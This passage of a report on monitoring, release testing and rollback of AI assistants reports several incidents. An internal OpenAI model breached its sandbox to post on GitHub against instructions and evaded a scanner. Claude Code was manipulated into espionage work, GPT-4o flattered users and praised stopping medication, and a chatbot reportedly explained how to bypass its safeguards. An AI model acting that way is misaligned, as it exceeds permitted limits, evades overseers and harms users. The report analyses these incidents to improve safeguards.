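1. Block the message or tool call. If the alert was wrong, the customer rephrases the request or asks for a person. Software can do this alone.
2. Warn the user. This works on people who did not know the rule, and does little against those who did.
3. Restrict the account. The retailer can switch off automatic refunds for one customer and leave the rest of the assistant available.
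4. Ban the account. A person should confirm this, and the customer should be able to appeal. Rao and colleagues cite research which found little public information on how developers respond to violations or whether they allow appeals.
5. Refer the case to the police. The operator loses control over what happens next and cannot take the report back.

The first four responses protect the product. Banning someone stops them from using a chatbot to plan violence, but it doesn't protect the people they may intend to hurt.

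### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the sequence in a letter of 26 February to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether it had broken the usage policies and whether to refer it to the police. They banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI required for a referral. The Wall Street Journal, citing anonymous sources, reported that about a dozen employees had debated whether to call the police, as summarised in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*.

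OpenAI had reasons to set a high threshold for referring users to the police. It told CityNews that unannounced police visits can be distressing and that referrals raise privacy concerns (*Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*, 2026). The number of users makes this a serious problem. If a rule wrongly flagged one user in 100,000, the police would receive reports about 1,000 harmless people for every 100 million users.

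The ban failed too, because the shooter also used a second account. OpenAI has a system for finding banned users who return, but it discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public.

O'Leary made four commitments:

- OpenAI would keep strengthening its criteria for referrals. It had already relaxed them, so that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would have referred the account.
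- It would set up direct contacts with Canadian police.
- It would direct users in distress to help in their own area.
- It would improve its detection of returning users and periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems for detecting potential violence.

OpenAI made these commitments in a letter, and outsiders had trouble checking them. OpenAI did not answer reporters who asked when it had changed the criteria, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. The minister, Evan Solomon, said in BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* that he had not yet seen a detailed plan for carrying out the commitments. Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* noted that it was unclear whether the changes would apply outside Canada.

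More details emerged in September 2026, when an American journalist published some of the shooter's conversations and reported that the chatbot had explained how to get around its own safeguards. The Canadian government said that this raised "serious questions" (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). British Columbia's attorney general asked for changes to the Criminal Code to make AI accountable (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*). *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes another media report alleging that ChatGPT gave the shooter weapons advice in the months before the attack. If the chatbot gave any of this advice after the June ban, failing to catch the shooter's second account may have mattered as much as deciding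 not to call the police.

To judge the referral threshold fairly, rather than in hindsight, one would need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI reviewed in 2025 and how many of their owners went on to hurt anyone. But the case does show that monitoring can fail even after the classifier has worked. The automated system found the account and people examined it, and the failures came in the referral decision and in the search for other accounts. An operator can prepare for both by writing its referral criteria with outside experts before it needs them, naming the people who decide, finding out which police force to call, and searching for linked accounts whenever it bans someone for violence.

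### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

A harmful user may also be an organisation with many targets. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes suspicious activity that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and that turned out to be a spying campaign. Anthropic labels the case GTG-1002 and attributes the campaign with "high confidence" to a group backed by the Chinese state. The attackers had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into doing 80 to 90 per cent of the intrusion work against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic: China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025).

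Unlike most of the agent incidents of 2026, this one involved a released product. Cases like it are also hard for a classifier that judges one message at a time. Companies pay security testers to look for weaknesses in their systems, and many of a tester's requests are the same as an attacker's. The difference is whether the target agreed, which is rarely clear from a single message. The number of targets and the sequence of steps are better evidence, but someone has to put them together. At Anthropic, a dedicated threat intelligence team does this when it investigates real cases of misuse.

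National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that Anthropic then banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies and industry partners. Anthropic also updated its detection systems and added new classifiers, which, unlike the bans, may also catch other groups that work in the same way.

The published figures come from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that its detection worked. They describe a campaign that Anthropic found, so they can't show how many it missed. Anthropic has continued to find others. The malware catalogue Malpedia lists 37 GTG-type labels under a misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026.

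### Monitoring agents that nobody is attacking

Patterns in account activity are little help in detecting an agent that oversteps its limits while working for an honest user. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes several such cases, involving a model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI had not released the model and was using it internally on a limited scale, but the same monitoring problem arises with any product whose agent works unattended for hours.

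In one internal OpenAI evaluation, the model worked on a public contest in training small language models. Staff had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public code site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment that was supposed to block outside access, and then submitted its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries.

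In another case, the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. A scanner blocked its first attempt, and the model worked around it. OpenAI concluded that steps that look acceptable individually can add up to something nobody would approve, which is the same problem as the split refund.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole session for signs that the model is bypassing a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

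Leaving that choice to the user is sensible when the user is an employee who is responsible for the result. It would not suit the retailer, because a customer who has just received four $80 refunds has an incentive to approve the fifth. Alerts from a customer-facing agent should therefore go to the retailer's own staff.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI rated all the misses as low severity. It did not report the catch rate, the number of sessions or the false alarm rate. The replays also did not always reproduce the original misbehaviour, because models vary from run to run. In one of the misses, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' computing environments. The attempt failed, but a company that keeps customer data in such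 environments might rate it as more severe.

OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. That is encouraging, but the result depends partly on the monitor being tested, so any circumvention it missed might not have been counted. OpenAI also says the first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions. The replay test should be repeated after each adjustment of this kind, because each one moves a threshold.

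### What developers publish about their monitoring

Sidhu and colleagues compared the public safety frameworks of 11 AI developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. For each practice, they recorded whether the developer describes it explicitly, mentions it only vaguely or does not mention it. The table shows the number of developers in each group.

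| Practice | Explicit | Vague | No mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounties (payments for reported flaws) | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Monitoring of users | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Channels for reporting problems | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Monitoring of outputs | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Red teaming (staged attacks) | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Escalation and whistleblowing | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Tracing outputs back to the system that produced them | 2 | 0 | 9 |

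Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI each have five explicit entries in these rows, and Meta has none. But the comparison covers what companies publish in these frameworks, which can differ greatly from what they do. Anthropic is marked "no mention" for user monitoring, yet it caught GTG-1002. OpenAI is marked "vague" on output monitoring, although its automated system found the Tumbler Ridge account. The marks are also somewhat inconsistent. xAI is marked "vague" on bug bounties, but the accompanying summary says its disclosure programme includes them.

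The comparison is most useful to a deployer as a list of questions for its supplier. The retailer should ask whether the supplier monitors its traffic, which kinds of misuse the supplier looks for, and how soon it would pass on an alert. The supplier may see only the retailer's account and not individual customers, so it could cut off the whole assistant because one customer abused it. The retailer can reduce that risk by sending a coded user number with each request, if the supplier accepts one, and by agreeing in advance on whom the supplier will call.

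## Testing an update and releasing it in stages

Monitoring detects a harmful update only after customers have used it. To catch it earlier, operators put each update through a series of checks, called gates, that it must pass before more people can use it. Most gates test for regressions, which are changes that make a system worse at something it did acceptably before.

The retailer's new line, "always leave the customer satisfied", went live as soon as marketing saved it, and the assistant split a $400 refund the same day. Suppose the retailer had instead treated the line as an update.

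| Gate | What it catches | What it misses | Who may stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written purpose and risk | Changes nobody needs; risks staff can name | Risks nobody thought of | Product owner |
| Fixed regression tests | Known faults that return | New kinds of fault | Test engineer |
| Safety and security tests | Known attacks and misuse | New attacks; harm without an attacker | Security lead |
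| Hands-on expert use | Odd behaviour that has no test yet | Rare faults | Lead tester |
| Running unseen beside the old version | Fairly common faults in realistic conversations | How customers react to the new replies | Monitoring team |
| Canary release (1% of customers) | Frequent faults in real use | Rare faults and slow harm | Engineer on duty |
| Wider stages (10%, then 50%) | Less frequent faults; overloaded systems | Very rare faults and slow harm | Engineer on duty |
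| Full release | Whatever is left, at full cost | Harm that nobody measures | Engineer on duty |

### Before any customer is involved

The written statement covers what will change, what should improve, what could get worse and which figures would show it. Marketing's line is meant to reduce complaints, and the obvious risk is that the assistant gives money away. Anyone who writes down that risk will probably ask for a test of it. The statement should list every part that changes, including the model version and the classifier settings, because updates that are harmless separately can cause harm in combination.

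Regression tests are a fixed set of conversations with known acceptable outcomes, and the best source of these conversations is past failures. The coffee-machine session belongs in the set. The new version passes if it refers the customer to staff after the tool rejects the $400 refund. Running each test once is not enough, because the output varies. If the new version splits the refund one time in ten, a single run will miss the fault 90 per cent of the time, while 20 runs will all miss it about 12 per cent of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12).

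Fixed tests become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a standard set of forbidden requests that recent models handled almost perfectly, so the scores no longer showed whether a new model was safer. OpenAI built a harder set from realistic conversations. A bad score can also come from a faulty test. When GPT-5.5 did poorly on hateful content in April 2026, OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate hateful text, a task its policies allow. Staff should therefore investigate a failed test before they conclude that the update is at fault, and hold the release until they finish.

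Security tests have to allow for attackers who try more than once. Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attacks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 1,810 prompt injections. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an attacker with 15 attempts had an estimated 8.5 per cent chance of success, down from 27.0 per cent against the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The retailer can run the same kind of test by planting instructions in fake product reviews, repeating each attack many times and checking whether the assistant calls the refund tool. OpenAI runs many of its tests without safeguards to see how the model behaves by itself, but a deployer should test the complete product because that is what its customers will use.

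In hands-on testing, experienced people use the new version for hours without a script. They have too few conversations to find rare faults, but they notice things that no existing metric measures.

### Running the new version unseen

The operator can also let the new version answer real conversations without showing the answers to customers. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company does this with past conversations:

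1. Software picks user messages at random from recent conversations, keeps each conversation up to that message and removes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Other models, with fixed grading instructions, estimate how often each known misbehaviour will occur after release.
5. After the release, the same graders label real traffic, and staff compare the results with the forecast.

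In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested their simulation method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparable cases where a fault became at least 1.5 times more or less common. OpenAI's existing tests with difficult prompts did so in 7 of the 13.

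The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were less impressive. Overall, they were no better than assuming that each fault would stay as common as in the previous model. For "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search, the researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They blame most of their large errors on differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which engineers can reduce. For now, the method is useful for warning of large changes, but a favourable forecast is only a weak reason to approve a release.

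Simulated conversations are harder for a model to recognise as tests than ordinary test sets are. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with customers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 took simulated conversations for tests 5.1 per cent of the time and real ones 5.4 per cent of the time, but recognised some traditional test sets almost every time. Simulation can't measure faults rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. It also produces only one reply per conversation, so it doesn't show what the customer would do next.

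An agent needs simulated tools for this gate, or the unseen version would issue real refunds. When OpenAI simulated coding agents on 120,000 sessions by its own employees, a second model simulated the tools, with access to past tool responses and a copy of the code. The retailer needs only a dummy refund tool that enforces the $100 limit and logs every call. If the agent followed a refused call with five smaller ones, the log would show them and no money would be paid out. Privacy rules still apply because the conversations are real. OpenAI removed identifying details and used only chats from people who allow the company to improve its models with their data.

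### What a canary can detect

In a canary release, a small share of customers get the new version while the rest keep the old one. For the example service, a 1 per cent canary covers 10,000 conversations a day. How long the canary has to run depends on how common the fault is and how large a rise the retailer wants to detect.

Suppose that a fault occurs in a share *p*₁ of conversations with the old version and *p*₂ with the new one. The number of conversations needed for each version is approximately

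*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided 5 per cent test, so if the versions are equally good, the retailer will wrongly see a difference, in either direction, 5 per cent of the time. The 0.84 comes from 80 per cent power, which means the retailer will detect a real change of this size four times out of five.

If the assistant quotes the wrong return deadline in 2 per cent of conversations and the new version raises this to 3 per cent, *n* is 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.01², or about 3,800. The canary handles that many conversations in about nine hours. If the assistant shows a customer someone else's address in 1 conversation per 100,000 and the new version doubles the rate, *n* is about 2.35 million.

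| Share on the new version | Conversations a day | Time to detect a rise from 2% to 3% | Time to detect a rise from 1 to 2 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9 hours | 235 days |
| 10% | 100,000 | 55 minutes | 24 days |
| 50% | 500,000 | 11 minutes | 5 days |

Running a canary for 235 days is impractical. Comparing the canary with all of the old version's traffic, instead of an equal number of conversations, shortens the test, but it would still take months. For small rates, detecting a doubling takes about 23.5/*p*₁ conversations per version.

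Testing the update on a larger share of conversations gives an answer sooner but exposes the same number of customers. Whether the retailer collects its 2.35 million conversations over 235 days or five, the update will expose the addresses of about 24 customers who would have been safe with the old version. A small canary limits the damage a frequent fault can do before anyone reacts. A fault that lasts six hours affects at most 2,500 conversations at 1 per cent, compared with 250,000 after a full release.

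If the retailer sees no faults in a day's 10,000 conversations, it can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only fault rates above about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, it would still see no faults about 5 per cent of the time (0.9997^10,000 ≈ 0.05). The same rate could mean 300 faults a day at full traffic.

All these figures assume that conversations are independent, but some customers return. Someone who comes back five times about the same broken lamp may hit the same fault each time, which gives the retailer little more information than one conversation would. If customers average *m* conversations each during the canary and the correlation between one customer's conversations is *ρ*, the retailer needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as many conversations. With five conversations each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so the retailer needs about 6,900 conversations instead of 3,800.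 A day of 10,000 conversations without a fault would then be consistent with a fault rate of up to about 5 in 10,000, instead of 3.

The retailer should therefore assign each customer, rather than each conversation, to a version, and account for repeat conversations from the same customer when comparing results. Assigning by customer also prevents someone from getting different answers from two versions. A canary should run for at least a full week, even if the calculated minimum is nine hours, because people who shop on a Monday morning differ from those who shop on a Saturday night.

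Running many tests makes false alarms more likely. If staff check for 20 kinds of fault, each at the 5 per cent significance level, they have a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm when nothing is wrong and the tests are independent (1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64). Retesting the same figures every hour has a similar effect. The usual remedies are to name one or two main measures in advance, require stronger evidence from the others, and fix the test times.

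The retailer also has to recognise the faults. Reading 3,800 conversations from each version, at three minutes each, would take 380 hours, so it needs an automatic grader and people who check a sample of the grader's labels.

### Who may stop a release

People who have worked on an update for months can usually find a reason to continue, so the retailer should write its stop conditions before the canary starts. For the refund assistant, they might be:

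- One confirmed case in which the assistant shows a customer another customer's data or gets around the refund limit.
- A fault rate clearly above the old version's when the canary reaches its planned size.
- Refunds per 1,000 conversations more than 10 per cent above the old version's over a full day.
- A failure of logging or monitoring, because nobody can then judge the other conditions.

The first condition covers faults that are too rare for the statistics to detect. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations will appear in a 1 per cent canary about once in ten days, and by the time a second case appears, the update may have reached everyone. Staff should stop the release at the first case and investigate it, even though the old version may turn out to have the same fault.

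The engineer on duty should be able to stop the release at any hour, without anyone else's approval, and send the canary customers back to the old version. Continuing the release should require approval from someone who isn't responsible for the launch date, and that person should write down why they approved it. A manager who wants to override an earlier gate, such as a tester's objection, should need the same approval and written explanation.

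### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known bad update passed nearly all of its pre-release checks. On 24 April 2025 the company began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. By the next day it had reached all users, at a time when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic, which meant that it flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. When one user reported stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, it said it was proud of them, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025).

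OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In the last phase of training, several reward signals score the model's responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, stored memories and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and the new signal rewarded such answers.

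The combined model then went through review. Results were generally good in the offline tests, which use prepared conversations, and in the A/B test, a comparison in which a small group of users received the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour prohibited it and its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Managers gave the good test results more weight than the testers' vague doubts and approved the update.

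A larger A/B test would not have helped, because the test measured approval through thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the update had trained the model to win approval. The test therefore missed the same problems as the training. In the retailer's case, a customer satisfaction survey would make the line "always leave the customer satisfied" look like a success, because customers who receive refunds they aren't owed are very satisfied.

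Willison (2025), a software developer, writes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary that borrows OpenAI's title, that the worst mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results outweigh the testers' concerns. That is clearly right in hindsight, but OpenAI does not report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, and a company that blocked an update whenever a tester felt uneasy would release very little. A more practical rule is to delay the release long enough to test the concern. Someone asks the tester what seems wrong, writes 50 conversations that would trigger the problem and runs both versions on them. That takes perhaps a day, and here it might well have exposed the problem.

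OpenAI watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the harm, and on Monday they began to restore the previous version. This took about 24 hours. In its first public account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The fuller account followed on 2 May and promised to:

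- treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good;
- add tests for sycophancy to the release process;
- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision;
- improve the offline tests and A/B comparisons;
- in some cases, let volunteers try an update before release;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

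### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

Georgetown Law's July 2025 review was sceptical because OpenAI had published only general descriptions of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them. OpenAI also had not disclosed who approved the April update or what score an update needed to pass.

OpenAI published some evidence a week later, with GPT-5. It reported a sycophancy score of 0.052 for its new main model on prepared conversations, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users. OpenAI was now measuring sycophancy at both of the stages where it had missed the problem in April, but it published no pass mark. It had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in GPT-5's training. If similar graders produced both scores, the test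 could miss the same problems as the training, as had happened with the thumbs-up data.

Updates to existing models also received more scrutiny. In October 2025 OpenAI published a comparison of the August and October versions of ChatGPT's default model, for which it created new tests of emotional reliance and of conversations with people who show signs of psychosis or mania. The company now announces small changes too. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a May 2026 update that made GPT-5.5 Instant easier to read. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes a claim that the same update reduced sycophancy, but the claim includes no figure.

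It is harder to judge whether a bad result now blocks a release. OpenAI released GPT-5 with statistically significant regressions on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. Its researchers rated the sexual exploitation failures as low in severity, and the company promised to follow up on both categories. By September 2026, OpenAI required Astra-based models to pass alignment tests before employees could use them, and then to go through a period of restricted internal use. On this record, OpenAI has kept its promises to measure and to announce. Blocking releases has become formal practice at least for its most dangerous models, but the public can't see which updates, if any, it has stopped for behaviour like GPT-4o's.

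### Releasing a capability by type of user

A canary release goes to customers chosen at random, which suits estimating a fault rate but is the wrong method when some people could use the new capability to cause harm. In its September 2026 release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI therefore based access on who the users were.

Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) separates the general release from access to the strongest cyber features. The general version went first to a limited group of organisations, and OpenAI planned to extend it within days to paying ChatGPT users and companies that use the API. Access for advanced security work began with a small group of "alpha testers". OpenAI declined to name them, but Fortune (2026) reported that they included the US government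 and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. Defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue were next. Accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk get a version that refuses a wider range of cyber requests.

OpenAI also delayed parts of the release while it strengthened the safeguards, and it reran the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that they no longer worked. It expected the first safeguards to be stricter than it ultimately wants. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may flag legitimate work. Starting strict and loosening later is sensible when one missed attack could do great harm, but it inconveniences honest users at first.

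Staging by type of user limits who can do harm. It gives little evidence of how often things will go wrong, because carefully chosen security professionals behave differently from the public. It also depends on knowing who is behind an account, and a thief who steals a trusted tester's password gets the tester's access. The retailer could combine the two methods, for example by giving a new refund tool to its own staff first, then to a random 1 per cent of customers with a long purchase history, and only later to new accounts, where most of the fraud in its logs occurs.

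### When a fix cannot wait

The gates are suitable only when it is safe to delay the update. If an attacker has found a hidden instruction that makes the assistant reveal addresses, they can keep using it while the fix is being tested. NCSC and CISA ask providers both to test updates and to fix problems quickly, but don't explain how to choose between the two.

A hurried fix can do more damage than the flaw. A new filter that blocks 1 per cent of harmless conversations would turn away 10,000 customers a day. The retailer needs a short route for emergencies, with limits that keep it from becoming the usual one:

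- An emergency change may only tighten. Staff may switch off a tool, block a data source or lower a limit. A new model or a looser rule goes through every gate.
- The regression tests still run, since software can do this in minutes.
- If the attack isn't yet under way, the fix spends an hour at 10 per cent of traffic. That is about 4,200 conversations, enough to detect a fault that rises from 2 to 3 per cent.
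- Two people approve it, one of them from outside the team that wrote it.
- The fix goes through the skipped gates within three days. It shouldn't lapse automatically at the deadline, because that would reopen the hole. A senior manager has to extend it in writing.

In the address case, the quickest safe change is to stop the assistant from reading product reviews. This removes a convenience for customers but gives engineers time to build a proper filter. OpenAI did something similar in the GPT-4o episode, changing the system prompt on Sunday night and replacing the model afterwards. As OpenAI later noted, a system prompt is easy to modify but affects a model less than further training does, so a prompt change is usually a stopgap.

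### Version pinning and model retirement

The retailer can test its own updates, but the supplier's updates may arrive untested. The usual protection is version pinning, in which a customer's software requests one exact version of a model instead of the newest. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* reports that OpenAI changed the tone and style of GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026. Companies using the unpinned model name "gpt-5.2-chat-latest" received the change.

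A pinned model doesn't get later improvements, including better resistance to attacks, so the retailer should run each new version through its gates soon after it appears. Pinning also usually keeps only the model unchanged. The supplier may still change its classifiers or serving software, so the retailer should rerun its regression tests every week, even if the supplier hasn't announced a change.

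The supplier eventually retires the old version. In May 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 90 days' notice for its o3 model but only 30 for GPT-4.5, according to The Decoder. Retirement dates can also differ between products. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but did not change the API at that time, so a company that builds on the API has to follow the API's own schedule.

Thirty days is too short if the retailer needs a week for testing, a week to adapt its prompts, a week at 1 per cent and two weeks for the wider stages, which total 35 days even if everything goes well. Its contract should guarantee at least 90 days, along with early access to the replacement. NCSC and CISA also advise companies to be ready to switch critical systems to an alternative if a supplier fails to meet their security criteria. A second model that has already passed the tests would also help if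 the current model is retired suddenly.

Retesting has to cover more than the quality of replies. The retailer has to recalibrate its classifier thresholds, and the supplier's safeguards may also behave differently. According to OpenAI, when Astra's monitor flags a possible unauthorised action, it may prompt a ChatGPT user to review the action, but if a company is using Astra through the API, the task stops. If the assistant stops after issuing a refund but before telling the customer, the customer will probably request the refund again. The retailer's test set should therefore include sessions that stop partway through.

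### When an update requires new legal documents

Most updates require no new filing under the EU's AI Act, but the provider of a high-risk system must repeat the conformity assessment, the formal check against the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43, if a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider described in advance in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The provider must still record smaller changes in the technical documentation, which has to be kept up to date.

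If the retailer builds its own model-based tool to rank job applicants, it should therefore describe in its first assessment under the Act how it will replace the underlying model and which test results the replacement must achieve. Otherwise, a new model that ranks people differently could require a new assessment. These rules, like the logging duties, start in December 2027 for recruitment tools. If a company that only uses someone else's high-risk system substantially modifies it, the company becomes the system's provider and takes on all the paperwork. None of this applies to the refund assistant, which is not high-risk.

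The supplier has a separate duty under Article 53, already in force, to keep the technical documentation of its general-purpose model current. As a rough test, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a company that retrains another company's model as the provider of a new model if the retraining uses more than a third of the original training's computing power. A retailer that trains a model further on its own refund conversations will use far less than that.

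New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to frontier developers, not ordinary deployers. Like the similar California law, it requires these developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. They must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, which leaves much of the decision to them.

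Both laws have separate duties for incidents. Neither was written with a change of tone in mind. An update like GPT-4o's, which made a chatbot more agreeable without giving it dangerous new abilities, might not count as substantial under either law. If it didn't, business customers would learn about it from the supplier's release notes, a notice clause in their contracts or their own tests.

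## Detecting a harmful change and reversing it

Some harmful changes pass every release check, and others never go through one, such as when an engineer moves traffic between servers, a supplier adjusts its software, or an employee edits a prompt without permission. In either case, the operator has to notice the fault in the live service, decide how much to switch off, and return to a version that worked.

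### Finding a fault in the live service

The retailer can send fixed test prompts to its own assistant all day, by the same route that customers use. Each prompt should have one right answer that software can check, such as the return deadline for a lamp bought on 3 March. If a fault affects 0.5 per cent of requests at random, one test a minute has a 95 per cent chance of hitting it within about ten hours (0.995^600 ≈ 0.05), and ten tests a minute within about one hour. The tests have to reach every region and server, because tests that reach only Frankfurt can't detect a faulty machine in Ohio.

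Complaints reveal problems that nobody wrote a test for, but they arrive late and are often vague. The retailer should count them per 1,000 conversations, so that higher traffic alone doesn't raise the figure.

Business customers can also test their supplier. In June 2026, Willison (2026) used a script that sent "hi" to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 about once a minute and recorded the minute when he lost access. This test checks only whether the model answers. The retailer needs its regression tests to find out whether the answers have become worse.

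### How an average hides a fault

A control chart plots a rate over time between two limits, and staff investigate when a point falls outside them. For a rate *p* measured over *n* conversations, the usual limits are

*p* ± 3√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Chance alone puts about one point in 370 outside these limits. Suppose the retailer's serving software runs on 200 servers and 2 per cent of conversations normally lead to a customer complaint. A bad setting on one server then raises that server's complaint rate to 10 per cent.

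| Chart | Conversations a day | Usual complaints | Complaints with the fault | Complaint rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All servers | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 20,400 | 2.040% | 2.042% |
| Faulty server | 5,000 | 100 | 500 | 10% | 2.6% |

The combined chart raises no alarm, although complaints on one server are five times as common as usual. Real complaint rates also vary by weekday and season, so the combined chart would need even wider limits.

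Separate charts by region, hardware, model version and customer group can reveal such faults, as long as every trace records which server handled the session. But more charts also produce more false alarms. With 200 charts, chance alone would cause about one every two days. Setting the limits at four standard deviations instead of three reduces this to about one every 80 days, and the faulty server would still be far outside them. The retailer can't draw these charts for the supplier's hardware, so it depends on the supplier to do so.

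Faults can also affect the same people repeatedly, because many services use sticky routing, which keeps sending a returning user to the same server. A fault in 0.5 per cent of conversations could then give a few thousand customers bad answers every time. Everyone else, probably including the staff who investigate the complaints, gets normal answers.

### Anthropic's three bugs in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how three bugs in its serving systems made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025, although the models themselves had not changed.

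| Bug | Start | Models | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix began 4 September and reached the last platform by 18 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 28 August for the Opus models, 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
| Lost words | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

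The first bug sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long inputs. It affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. The share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. On Amazon's cloud the share never exceeded 0.18 per cent, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004 per cent.

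About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. This was much higher than the share of requests misrouted because each person sends many messages. If each message independently has a 0.8 per cent chance of being misrouted, someone who sends 45 messages has a 30 per cent chance of at least one going astray (1 − 0.992^45 ≈ 0.30). Anthropic's routing was sticky, meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users fared much worse than others.

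The second bug was a wrong setting on servers with Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to text that made no sense in context, so an English reply might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error.

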